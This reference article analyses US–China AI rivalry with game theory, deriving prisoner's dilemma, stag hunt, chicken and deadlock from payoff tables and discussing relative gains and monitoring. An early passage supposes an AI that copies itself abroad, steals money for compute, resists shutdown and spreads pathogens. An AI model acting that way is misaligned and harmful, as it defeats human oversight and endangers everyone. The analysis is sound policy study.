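# Relative-gain and shared-catastrophe payoff structures in AI rivalry between states

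## The two fears, and how a rivalry is written as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Analysts of international security have long used it to study arms races and nuclear deterrence, and a growing literature applies it to rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) between states, usually the United States and China. Most of this literature concerns AI much more capable than today's. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would match people at most cognitive tasks, and a few writers think it already exists. *Superintelligence* would be far better than people at almost all such tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research would help build its own successors.

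A government that watches a rival work towards such a system can fear that the rival will succeed and use it to dominate others. It can also fear that either the rival or the government's own laboratories will lose control of the system, with ruinous results for everyone. The first fear is a reason to build quickly, and the second is a reason for all sides to slow down.

The choice between them matters in late 2026, when President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and when AI agents already do a large part of the engineering behind new AI. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, but they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one.

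### A rival's dominance

Suppose State A's AI project learns to track every submarine in State B's fleet, then to locate B's mobile missile launchers, and finally builds a missile defence that can stop any missiles that survive a first strike. B still has its warheads, but it can no longer threaten to retaliate with them. A can now dictate terms to B on trade, territory or even its form of government, perhaps without fighting.

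The parts of this scene come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which calls the result a "strategic monopoly". It distinguishes this from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck B's power grid but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the more common term, decisive strategic advantage, for a lead that its holder can keep indefinitely and turn into lasting global advantage. B can tolerate a six-month lead that it later closes, but a lead that lets A block B's recovery would end B's independence. Analysts disagree about whether AI could ever produce such a lead.

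If it did, A would gain and B would lose, because A's power to coerce B is the same thing as B's exposure to coercion. The two states therefore cannot both have the upper hand. A would gain even if it were not aggressive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that states care above all about their own survival, and even such a state has reason to value dominance, since it removes the danger of being dominated.

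### An AI system beyond anyone's control

Now suppose A's project goes wrong. A's engineers set 10,000 copies of an AI researcher to work on the next generation of AI, each copy thinking at about 100 times human speed. (The figures are an illustration by Hendrycks and colleagues.) Within months A is running systems that no person designed or fully understands. One of them pursues a goal its builders never intended. It copies itself into data centres abroad, steals money to buy more computing power and blocks attempts to shut it down. In the worst version that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, such a system takes over robots and uses them to spread engineered pathogens. Both states are exposed to this, because neither B's borders nor A's role in building the system gives any protection.

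The usual name for this is *loss of control*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly, to cover risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which AI systems actively undermine human control and slower ones in which people passively cede it. The stricter sense is more useful for analysing rivalry, provided that the harm also falls on both the builder and the rival, since a foreign government has little to fear from a model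 that merely refuses a shutdown command in one laboratory.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such an event is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *Singapore Consensus*, published in August 2026, describes today's systems as using limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. This falls well short of evidence that they could cause a full loss of control, so both fears are mainly about future systems.

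Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. A state might welcome a rival's failed missile test, but it has nothing to gain from a rival's runaway superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues infer that states have an incentive to give away solutions to the control problem, even to competitors. They cite the United States' decision during the Cold War to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

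The same project can cause both fears. B faces domination if A builds superintelligence and controls it, and catastrophe if A builds it but fails to control it. Both outcomes are bad for B, but A gains from the first and shares in the catastrophe of the second.

### Players, actions and payoffs

To write a situation as a game, an analyst names the *players*, lists the *actions* open to each, and assigns each player a *payoff* for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that is higher the more a player likes the result, for whatever reason. Two players with two actions each have four possible combinations, which fit in a two-by-two table.

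The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a small example. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would rather have two caps than one, and would rather have a cap of the wrong colour than nothing. Without knowing what the other will do, each must decide whether to give away their cap or keep it. Two caps score 3, the preferred cap 2, the less liked cap 1 and no cap 0. Each cell lists Bill's payoff first.

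| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill can reason one column at a time. If Rose gives, he gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. In both cases his *best response*, the action with the highest payoff given what she does, is to keep. An action that is the best response to everything the other player might do is *dominant*. Rose's position mirrors Bill's, so keeping is dominant for her as well.

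They therefore both keep their caps and get 1 each. That pair of actions is an *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) because neither player can gain by changing only their own action. If Bill alone switched to giving, his payoff would fall from 1 to 0. An equilibrium can still be a poor result, and here both would be better off exchanging caps. But the exchange is not an equilibrium, because each could do better still by keeping their own cap while the other gives theirs.

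Changing one payoff can change which outcomes are stable. Suppose Bill and Rose would each be so ashamed of taking both caps that two caps are worth only 1.5. If Rose gives, Bill now does best to give (2 against 1.5), and if she keeps, he still does best to keep. Neither action is dominant any longer, and there are two equilibria, one where both give and one where both keep. The theory identifies these equilibria but doesn't predict which one Bill and Rose will reach, since that depends on what each expects of the other.

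Game theorists have standard names for the four payoffs in this kind of table. T is the *temptation*, the payoff for taking advantage of a cooperative partner. R is the *reward* when both cooperate, P the *punishment* when neither does, and S the *sucker's payoff* for cooperating alone. In the original story of the caps, T is 3, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. Knowing the order of the four numbers is enough to find the best responses. Their sizes matter when the outcome depends on chance, because a player then has to consider the *expected payoff*. This is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

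### The rivalry as a table

In the AI version, the players are two states. Each can *race*, by developing frontier AI as fast as possible, or *hold back*, by developing it only as fast as safety allows.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **State A races** | T, S | P, P |

T is now what a state expects from racing alone, and S is what it expects from holding back while its rival races. If loss of control is so terrible that even a lone racer would rather not risk it, R is higher than T. If the main danger is a rival's lead, T remains the highest payoff and S is the lowest. Different rankings of the four payoffs give different games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken.

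The table leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that more than two states could eventually build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues justify a two-player model on the grounds that few places have the computing power and talent, but they expect that with more players, restraint would be rational under narrower conditions.

A state is also not a single decision-maker. An American administration has elections to win, and companies lobby it. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors associated with the United States constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. If that is right, interested parties have supplied some of the payoffs a government has in mind.

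Real governments also choose repeatedly over years. A state that can answer a rival's racing this year by racing next year can make threats and promises that a game with a single choice leaves out. It can also take a middle course, spending more on safety while development continues. The first success may not end the rivalry, because the state that came second may go on to build its own superintelligence. The simplified game still captures the incentive, which is whatever action leaves a state better off given what its rival does.

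### Worst outcome and worst cell

An outcome is something that finally happens, such as domination by a rival or loss of control. A cell of the table is a pair of actions, which may lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. Both states racing is therefore not necessarily the worst cell even if loss of control is the worst outcome, though people who rank the outcomes that way often conclude that it is.

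*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI systems, includes one in which a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. The public fears both falling behind and unleashing technology that nobody can control. Yet the worst outcome for the minister, by far, is to accept limits while the rival secretly accelerates.

Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example of how a state could decide to build superintelligence despite the danger. The state is on the verge of building one and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one, and it regards the rival's dominance as equally bad as a loss of control. Building therefore halves its chance of a worst outcome, so a state bent on survival builds, at some risk to all humanity. The example treats the rival's conduct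 as fixed. Katzke and Futerman also argue that both states would do better if both abstained.

The same thing can happen when a state considers loss of control far worse than being dominated. In a simple example, dominating the rival has a payoff of 100, being dominated −100, joint restraint 0, and loss of control −500 for both states. Each racing project carries an independent 10 per cent risk of loss of control, so two projects together carry a 19 per cent risk (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If control is kept, a lone racer always dominates, and two racers each have an even chance of dominating the other.

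- Holding back alone: 0.10 × (−500) + 0.90 × (−100) = −140.
- Both racing: 0.19 × (−500) + 0.81 × 0 = −95.

Racing alone comes to 40 on the same assumptions, so holding back alone is the worst of the four cells. This is because a state that holds back alone is almost certain to be dominated if it escapes loss of control, even though loss of control is nearly twice as likely when both race and is five times as bad as domination. Both racing becomes the worst cell only when loss of control is more than ten times as bad as domination (a payoff below −1,000).

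People have disagreed about whether defeat or annihilation is worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which ranks defeat below annihilation, and they fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as preferring Nazi slavery to the chance of ending mankind, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that he would tolerate a risk of no more than three in a million. Taken literally, Compton's two statements together imply that the end of mankind is more than 300,000 times as bad as subjugation. For a government with his values, the cell in which both states race would be by far the worst.

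## One payoff table that yields four different games

Which game the rivals are playing depends on only two comparisons: whether both states racing is the worst cell, and whether a state would want to race if its rival held back. A single table is enough to make both, provided that each payoff separates what a state wins from or loses to its rival from what it risks losing to an AI system that nobody controls.

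### Building the table

The table below is this reference's own construction. It uses six quantities, all as a government judges them:

- *g* is the gain from dominating the rival.
- *d* is the loss from being dominated.
- *k* is what an arms race costs each state when both race.
- *L* is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe, meaning loss of control.
- *q1* is the probability of a catastrophe when one state races.
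- *q2* is the probability of a catastrophe when both race.

Joint restraint is the baseline, with a payoff of zero. Careful development may carry some risk, but a risk that is the same in all four cells doesn't affect comparisons between them. If one state races alone, it gains g, the other loses d, and both face the risk q1·L. If both race, neither dominates, and each loses k and faces the risk q2·L.

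| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 0, 0 | −d − q1·L, g − q1·L |
| **State A races** | g − q1·L, −d − q1·L | −k − q2·L, −k − q2·L |

In the standard notation, R is 0, T is g − q1·L, S is −d − q1·L and P is −k − q2·L.

The table assumes that a state racing alone always dominates its rival, and that neither state dominates if both race. If each had an even chance of dominating the other when both raced, k would have to include half the difference between d and g. The table also treats the two states as identical, which the United States and China are not.

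The method has a precedent in the study of conventional arms races. Lichbach (1990) worked out which restrictions on one family of utility functions produce a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, chicken or deadlock.

### Two comparisons and the games they allow

If the rival holds back, racing brings g − q1·L and holding back brings 0. Racing alone therefore pays if

g > q1·L.

If the rival races, racing brings −k − q2·L and holding back brings −d − q1·L. Matching the rival therefore pays if

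d − k > (q2 − q1)·L.

The left side is what a state gains by matching its rival, since it bears the losses of an arms race instead of those of domination. The right side is the extra danger, which includes only the difference between q2 and q1 because the rival's project has already exposed both states to q1. The prospect of catastrophe can therefore deter a state from starting a race without deterring it from joining one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that a second project adds no danger, so L drops out of the comparison.

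Research on cooperation calls the two motives "greed" and "fear". In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, greed is T − R, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner, and fear is P − S, the extra loss from cooperating alone. Fear in this sense is the loss from being left behind, and a worse catastrophe reduces it whenever a second project adds to the danger.

If a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it would race only if its rival did, the game is a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. If it would race only if its rival held back, the game is chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. If it does better by holding back whatever its rival does, holding back is dominant, and the game is usually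 called harmony.

The table produces only these four games as long as g, d and k are positive and a second racer doesn't make catastrophe less likely. Under those conditions, both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If only one state races, it does better than the one that holds back. Each state also prefers its rival to hold back, whatever it does itself. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, only these four games have all three properties.

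### The numbers

Let dominating the rival have a payoff of 5, being dominated a payoff of −10, and an arms race a payoff of −2. Each project again carries an independent 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, so q1 is 0.10 and q2 is 0.19. None of these numbers is an estimate. The payoff units are arbitrary, so only the ratios between payoffs matter, such as how many times worse a catastrophe is than being dominated.

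Start with a catastrophe that costs 30, three times as much as being dominated.

- Racing alone: 5 − 0.10 × 30 = 2.
- Both racing: −2 − 0.19 × 30 = −7.7.
- Holding back alone: −10 − 0.10 × 30 = −13.

These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (2 rather than 0) or races (−7.7 rather than −13). Both therefore race, and each ends up 7.7 points worse off than if both had held back.

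If the shared loss from catastrophe rises to 70 and nothing else changes, racing alone yields −2, and neither state would now break a joint restraint that it trusted. A state whose rival is racing still narrowly prefers to race, which yields −15.3, rather than hold back, which yields −17. The game is now a stag hunt. If the loss rises to 120, holding back alone yields −22 and joining the race yields −24.8, so a state holds back even if it expects to be dominated.

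Chicken requires different numbers. Suppose a state racing alone can take its time and runs only a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, while two states racing each other cut corners and run a 10 per cent risk each. Then q1 is 0.02 and q2 is still 0.19. If a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100, racing alone yields 3, the best result available. If both race, each gets −21, well below the −12 that a state gets by giving way.

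| Game | q1 | q2 | L | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.19 | 30 | 2 | 0 | −7.7 | −13 |
| Stag hunt | 0.10 | 0.19 | 70 | −2 | 0 | −15.3 | −17 |
| Harmony (holding back dominant) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 120 | −7 | 0 | −24.8 | −22 |
| Chicken | 0.02 | 0.19 | 100 | 3 | 0 | −21 | −12 |

### Two routes from racing to restraint

A state is better off racing alone only while L is below g/q1, and better off matching a racing rival only while L is below (d − k)/(q2 − q1). With independent risks of 10 per cent, these thresholds are 5/0.10 = 50 and 8/0.09, or about 89. The rivalry is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 50, a stag hunt when L is between 50 and 89, and harmony when L is above 89.

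If the gain from dominating doubles, so that g is 10, racing alone is worthwhile until L reaches 100. Matching a racing rival still stops being worthwhile at 89, because that threshold doesn't depend on g. When L is between 89 and 100, the game is chicken. At 95, for example, a state gets 0.5 from racing alone, −19.5 from giving way and −20.05 if both race.

The order of the tipping points depends on why the states race. A state that mainly fears being dominated (a large d) races because its rival does, so it has little reason to race if the rival reliably holds back. As the catastrophe grows, it first loses interest in racing alone, and the rivalry passes through a stag hunt. A state that mainly wants to dominate (a large g) has most to gain from racing when its rival holds back. If the rival races too, the state gets only an arms race and extra danger. As the catastrophe grows, the first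 thing it gives up is matching a rival that races, and the rivalry passes through chicken.

If the risks are independent, the route leads through a stag hunt when g × (1 − q1) is less than d − k, and through chicken when it is more. With these numbers, the threshold is a g of about 8.9. Chicken therefore doesn't require a state to value dominance more than it dreads subjection, because the cost of the arms race is also a reason not to match a racing rival.

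The exact tipping points depend on whether g and d count when a catastrophe follows. The table counts them in full, although a state that has lost control of its AI has hardly gained anything. If they count only when control is kept, the tipping points fall from 50 and 89 to 45 and 78, in the same order.

More elaborate models also have a middle zone in which both racing and restraint are stable. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state's threshold for racing depends on whether its rival is racing or paused. For a winner-takes-all race with a 15 per cent risk, little uncertainty about the technology and two equally capable states, their formulas imply that a state stops racing against a paused rival once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It stops racing against a racing rival only once the ratio reaches about 8.9. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating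 against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At middling risk, racing and a paced advance are both equilibria, and at high risk only the paced advance is. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

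Small differences in the estimated risk can also change the game. With the cost of catastrophe held at 100 and g back at 5, the game depends on the independent risk that each project carries. Below 5 per cent the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, from 5 to about 8.8 per cent they are in a stag hunt, and at 10 per cent holding back is dominant. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than these few percentage points.

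### Deadlock

In the table so far, racing gives a state only an advantage over its rival or protection from it. But faster AI development could also bring cures, economic growth and better defences against third parties, which a state would enjoy even if its rival had them too. If this benefit, *b*, is added to the payoff of any state that races, each state's payoff when both race is b − k − q2·L. If that is above 0, the states prefer a joint race to joint restraint, and the game is *deadlock*, with T > P > R > S.

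When b is 8 and L is 30, a state that races alone gets 10, each state gets 0.3 if both race, and a state that holds back alone gets −13. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here a treaty that made both sides hold back would leave each 0.3 worse off. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. He argues that "cooperation" has no meaning in such a case because there is no common interest for an agreement to serve.

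Deadlock is fragile on these numbers, since it ends once L passes about 32, but b still matters after that. Because b rewards racing whatever the rival does, raising it from 0 to 8 moves the two tipping points from 50 to 130 and from 89 to 178. When L is 70, the rivalry is a stag hunt with b at 0 but a prisoner's dilemma with b at 8. If a government expects large civilian benefits from speed, the potential catastrophe must therefore be much worse, or more probable, before that government stops wanting to race alone.

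A race can be a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma even if neither side cares about dominance. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) considers two parties deciding whether to start a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1, and each process started inflicts an expected damage of r on both parties. In the table's terms, b is 1 and g, d and k are all 0. If r is 1/4, the game is a deadlock, because both starting brings each party 1/2, which is better than the 0 they get by both abstaining. If r is 3/4, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Both starting brings each party −1/2, yet each still gains by starting, because it keeps the whole benefit while the damage is shared. If r is 3/2, starting harms even the party that does it. No value of r produces a stag hunt or chicken, because starting stops being worthwhile at r = 1 whether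 or not the other party starts.

### The equilibria of each game

| Game | Ranking | Does racing alone pay? | Does matching a racer pay? | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Yes | Yes | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | No | Yes | Both hold back; both race; one mixed |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Yes | No | Only A races; only B races; one mixed |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | No | No | Both hold back |
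| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Yes | Yes | Both race |

In a *mixed* equilibrium, each state chooses at random, with odds that make the other indifferent between racing and holding back. In the chicken example above, each holds back with probability 0.75, so both race about 6 per cent of the time. In the stag hunt example, each holds back with probability of about 0.46. Governments are unlikely to make such a decision at random, so the probabilities make more sense as each side's uncertainty about the other. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* notes that choosing among the three equilibria of chicken requires a further criterion.

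"Both race" appears three times in the table, so seeing two states race doesn't show which game they are playing. They may be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, or content in a deadlock. Oye cites a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts assume the first two too readily. When observing conflict, Oye advises considering deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest. This advice is hard to apply to AI, because a government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely may see a deadlock where a better-informed one would see a prisoner's dilemma.

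The games also differ in what a state has to know to choose its best action. In the prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is best. A state's own payoffs are also enough to identify its best action in deadlock and harmony. In a stag hunt or chicken, the best action depends on what the rival will do, so the outcome can depend on intelligence about the rival's plans and on the rival's reasons to conceal or advertise them.

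People don't always follow the equilibria. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more in each round, but a player who won or tied the race that way could suffer a setback. Unlike a loss of control, the setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The researchers set its maximum probability at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If players never vary their choice, the payoffs make the 10 per cent version a deadlock, in which unsafe development is the only equilibrium, and the other two versions stag hunts.

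The 338 volunteers in the analysis nevertheless behaved much the same in all three versions. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two versions. An opponent's last choice predicted a player's next choice better than the level of risk did.

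## Relative gains and the prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs so far cover only each state's own outcome. A government may also care how well its rival does, and may turn down a benefit because the rival would gain more. This gives it an extra reason to race, since racing while the rival holds back does the rival great harm. Even a mild preference of this kind can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither state will hold back unless it expects the other to detect and punish cheating.

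### The debate over relative gains

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists argued that international institutions could help states cooperate even though no world government enforces their promises. Fearon (1998) recalls in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* that theorists of cooperation described international problems with simple two-by-two games and concentrated on the prisoner's dilemma. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a contest for power and security, thought the institutionalists were too hopeful.

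The best-known realist reply came from Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that their basic goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. A state will therefore refuse an arrangement that would bring it large gains if it thinks its partner will gain more. Grieco also put the idea into a formula:

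utility = own payoff − s × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

The weight s (distinct from the sucker's payoff, S) measures how much a state minds a gap in payoffs. If s is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco thought s is always above 0, even between allies.

Lieshout (1992) pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula allows some agreements that Grieco's verbal rule rejects. If an agreement is worth 25 to a state and 60 to its partner, the state refuses under the verbal rule because its partner gains 35 more. Under the formula, if s is 0.7, the state accepts because its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, just above zero. It refuses only if s is above 25/35, or about 0.71. Lieshout considered this a defect because the formula was meant to express the realist view, but it is an advantage for AI because a government can then weigh its rivalry against a danger to itself.

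Lieshout also objected that Grieco neglected what would happen without the agreement. A state will join an alliance that benefits its partner more than itself if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Similarly, a state that leads in AI might accept a pause that mainly helped its rival if it thought the alternative was a race likely to ruin both.

### What rivalry does to the four games

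Grieco's formula changes only two of the four payoffs. When both states race or both hold back, their payoffs are equal, so the gap is zero. When one races alone, the gap is T − S, which equals g + d, the gain from dominating plus the loss from being dominated. With the standard numbers the gap is 15, so racing alone is worth T + 15s and holding back alone is worth S − 15s. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the gap, because it lowers both states' payoffs equally.

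In the stag hunt with L at 70, T is −2 and S is −17. Racing alone becomes as good as joint restraint when −2 + 15s = 0, which gives s = 2/15, or about 0.13. Above that value, each state wants to race even if it is certain its rival will hold back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At s = 0.2, for example, racing alone is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth −20.

A weight of 2/15 is small. A state that breaks joint restraint loses 2 points and makes its rival lose 17, so it must be willing to lose 1 point to make its rival lose 8.5. Many governments have accepted proportionally larger losses to hurt an adversary.

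| Game when s is 0 | T | R | P | S | What it becomes as s rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (L = 30) | 2 | 0 | −7.7 | −13 | No change |
| Stag hunt (L = 70) | −2 | 0 | −15.3 | −17 | Prisoner's dilemma above 0.13 |
| Harmony (L = 120) | −7 | 0 | −24.8 | −22 | Stag hunt above 0.19, prisoner's dilemma above 0.47 |
| Chicken (L = 100, q1 = 0.02) | 3 | 0 | −21 | −12 | Prisoner's dilemma above 0.60 |

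With independent risks of 10 per cent, the tipping points of 50 and 89 become 50 + 150s and 89 + 167s. At s = 1, where a state accepts a loss if its rival loses more than twice as much, the rivalry remains a prisoner's dilemma until the loss from the catastrophe reaches 200, four times the original 50. But no value of s produces a deadlock, because both states still prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

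These results partly match those in Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He found that between two states, concern with relative gains impedes cooperation and is an important justification for treating international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. He also found that this concern matters much less when the states' own payoffs don't already form a prisoner's dilemma. In the AI example, how much it matters depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the catastrophe is set at 70, a slight rivalry is enough to upset restraint. At 1,000, s would have to exceed 6.3, and the state would have to be willing to give up 1 point to take less than 1.2 from its rival.

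### When only the difference counts

A state that cares only about the difference between its payoff and its rival's values racing alone at 15, holding back alone at −15, and the other two cells at 0. L cancels out because a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, so racing is the dominant action whether each side would lose 30 or 30 million.

This is a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. It is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the two states are as content with a joint race as with joint restraint, and so they have nothing to gain from a treaty. Few if any governments are likely to have such preferences, but an official who argues that the country must win at any cost is reasoning as if it had them.

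In Grieco's formula, by contrast, a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 70 also lowers each state's utility by 70, whatever the value of s. A higher s increases the gain from racing alone without making the state care less about its own destruction. If s is high enough, that gain outweighs any fixed loss, so a state with a very high s behaves almost like one that cares only about the difference in payoffs.

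The formula can easily count the same motive twice. A government's estimate of d already includes the harm that a dominant rival could do to it, and the political scientist Robert Powell saw the possible use of force as the main reason to care about relative gains. So s should cover only any remaining dislike of the rival's success. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, goes further and, drawing on Harrison Wagner, calls the whole debate silly and out of focus. The formula is still a convenient way to see how much difference rivalry makes when the other numbers stay fixed.

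There is some sign of the leftover dislike. Trade is supposed to benefit both sides, yet Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, observe that politicians and the public seem increasingly concerned with winning against their trade partners. If people judge trade this way, they will probably judge a contest over superintelligence the same way.

Snidal found that relative gains matter even less when there are more than two states. Lieshout's numbers can illustrate why. A state that gets 25 from an agreement while its partner gets 60 is 35 behind if it compares itself only with that partner. If it instead compares itself with the average of its partner and three other states that get nothing, it is 10 ahead, because that average is 15.

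It is doubtful how far Snidal's result applies to AI. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, disputes the result for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Avoiding a global catastrophe is one such good. The summary relies, however, on the researcher's own master's dissertation. Snidal himself allowed that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states matter most, and the United States and China are currently well ahead of other countries in frontier AI.

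### The RAND model

Only one of two rival states can be the first to build AGI, whatever they feel about each other's success. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of the race to build it in 2016. They examined how the teams' research ability, their enmity and their uncertainty about one another affect the precautions they take, and so the chance of an AI disaster. Abraham and colleagues call this model foundational but object that it leaves out the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest. Their own model, published by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, is about those incentives.

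In the RAND model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between an accelerated programme (racing), which gives less priority to reducing risk, and a baseline programme (holding back). Exactly one country will develop AGI and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, because the second country can still adopt the technology. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

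If either country races, both suffer a harm, c. This covers loss of control, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and instability between great powers. The harm is the same whether one country races or both do.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. If both countries hold back, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that races alone has a 70 per cent chance of being first, so it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − c = 7.6 − c, while the other country expects 4.4 − c. If both race, each expects 6 − c.

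| Payoff | Formula | With c = 1 | With c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (racing alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| R (both hold back) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| P (both race) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| S (holding back alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Breaking joint restraint improves a country's prospects by 1.6 and costs it c. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

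The first bracket is how much racing improves the odds, and the second is the value of coming first instead of second. With these numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt when c rises above 1.6. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

A second racer adds nothing to c, so racing remains the best reply to a racing rival however large c is. Even if c were 100, a country would get −94 by racing against a racing rival and −95.6 by holding back. If the cost were 1 when one country raced and 3 when both did, T would be 6.6, R 6, S 3.4 and P 3, and the game would be chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic within their model, but acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer raised the cost.

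Two changes to the model would also make racing less tempting without changing anyone's view of the danger. If the winner shared more of the benefits, so that B rose from 2 to 6, the switch would come at c = 0.8 instead of 1.6. The same would happen if racing improved the odds less and x rose to 0.4. But if coming second meant domination and B were −10, the switch would not come until c = 4.

Adding Grieco's weight, s, to this model also multiplies the temptation by 1 + 2s, so an s of 0.5 raises the switching point from 1.6 to 3.2. A government that resents its rival's success even this moderately would need to consider the shared danger twice as harmful before it stopped wanting to race alone.

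### Making restraint last

If two states play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can make its restraint conditional on the other's. In the simplest such strategy, the *grim trigger*, a state holds back until its rival races, then races forever.

If the states know which round of the game is the last, neither has any reason to hold back in it, since no punishment can follow. Because both will race in the last round anyway, neither has any reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With no known end, restraint can be an equilibrium if both states care enough about the future.

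For AI, whether mutual restraint lasts depends largely on whether a state can detect cheating before it succeeds. In the prisoner's dilemma with L at 30, a state gets 2 if it dominates its rival (T), 0 if both show restraint (R) and −7.7 if both race (P). Suppose a state that cheats either dominates its rival or is found out in time, in which case both race. If z is the chance of being found out in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 2(1 − z) − 7.7z. This is lower than the payoff from continued restraint once z exceeds about 21 per cent.

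Monitoring must be more reliable if the states fear catastrophe less. With L at 10, T is 4 and P is −3.9, so z must exceed 51 per cent. The same is true if the states are more hostile. With L at 30 and s at 1, racing alone is worth 17, and z must exceed 69 per cent. Hostile governments that doubt the danger therefore need the most reliable inspections but are also the least likely to admit foreign inspectors.

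Most international agreements are easier to enforce than an agreement on AI. A country whose partner breaks a tariff agreement can raise its own tariffs the next year. But if cheating on an AI agreement produces a lasting AI monopoly, the victim may have no way to punish the cheater.

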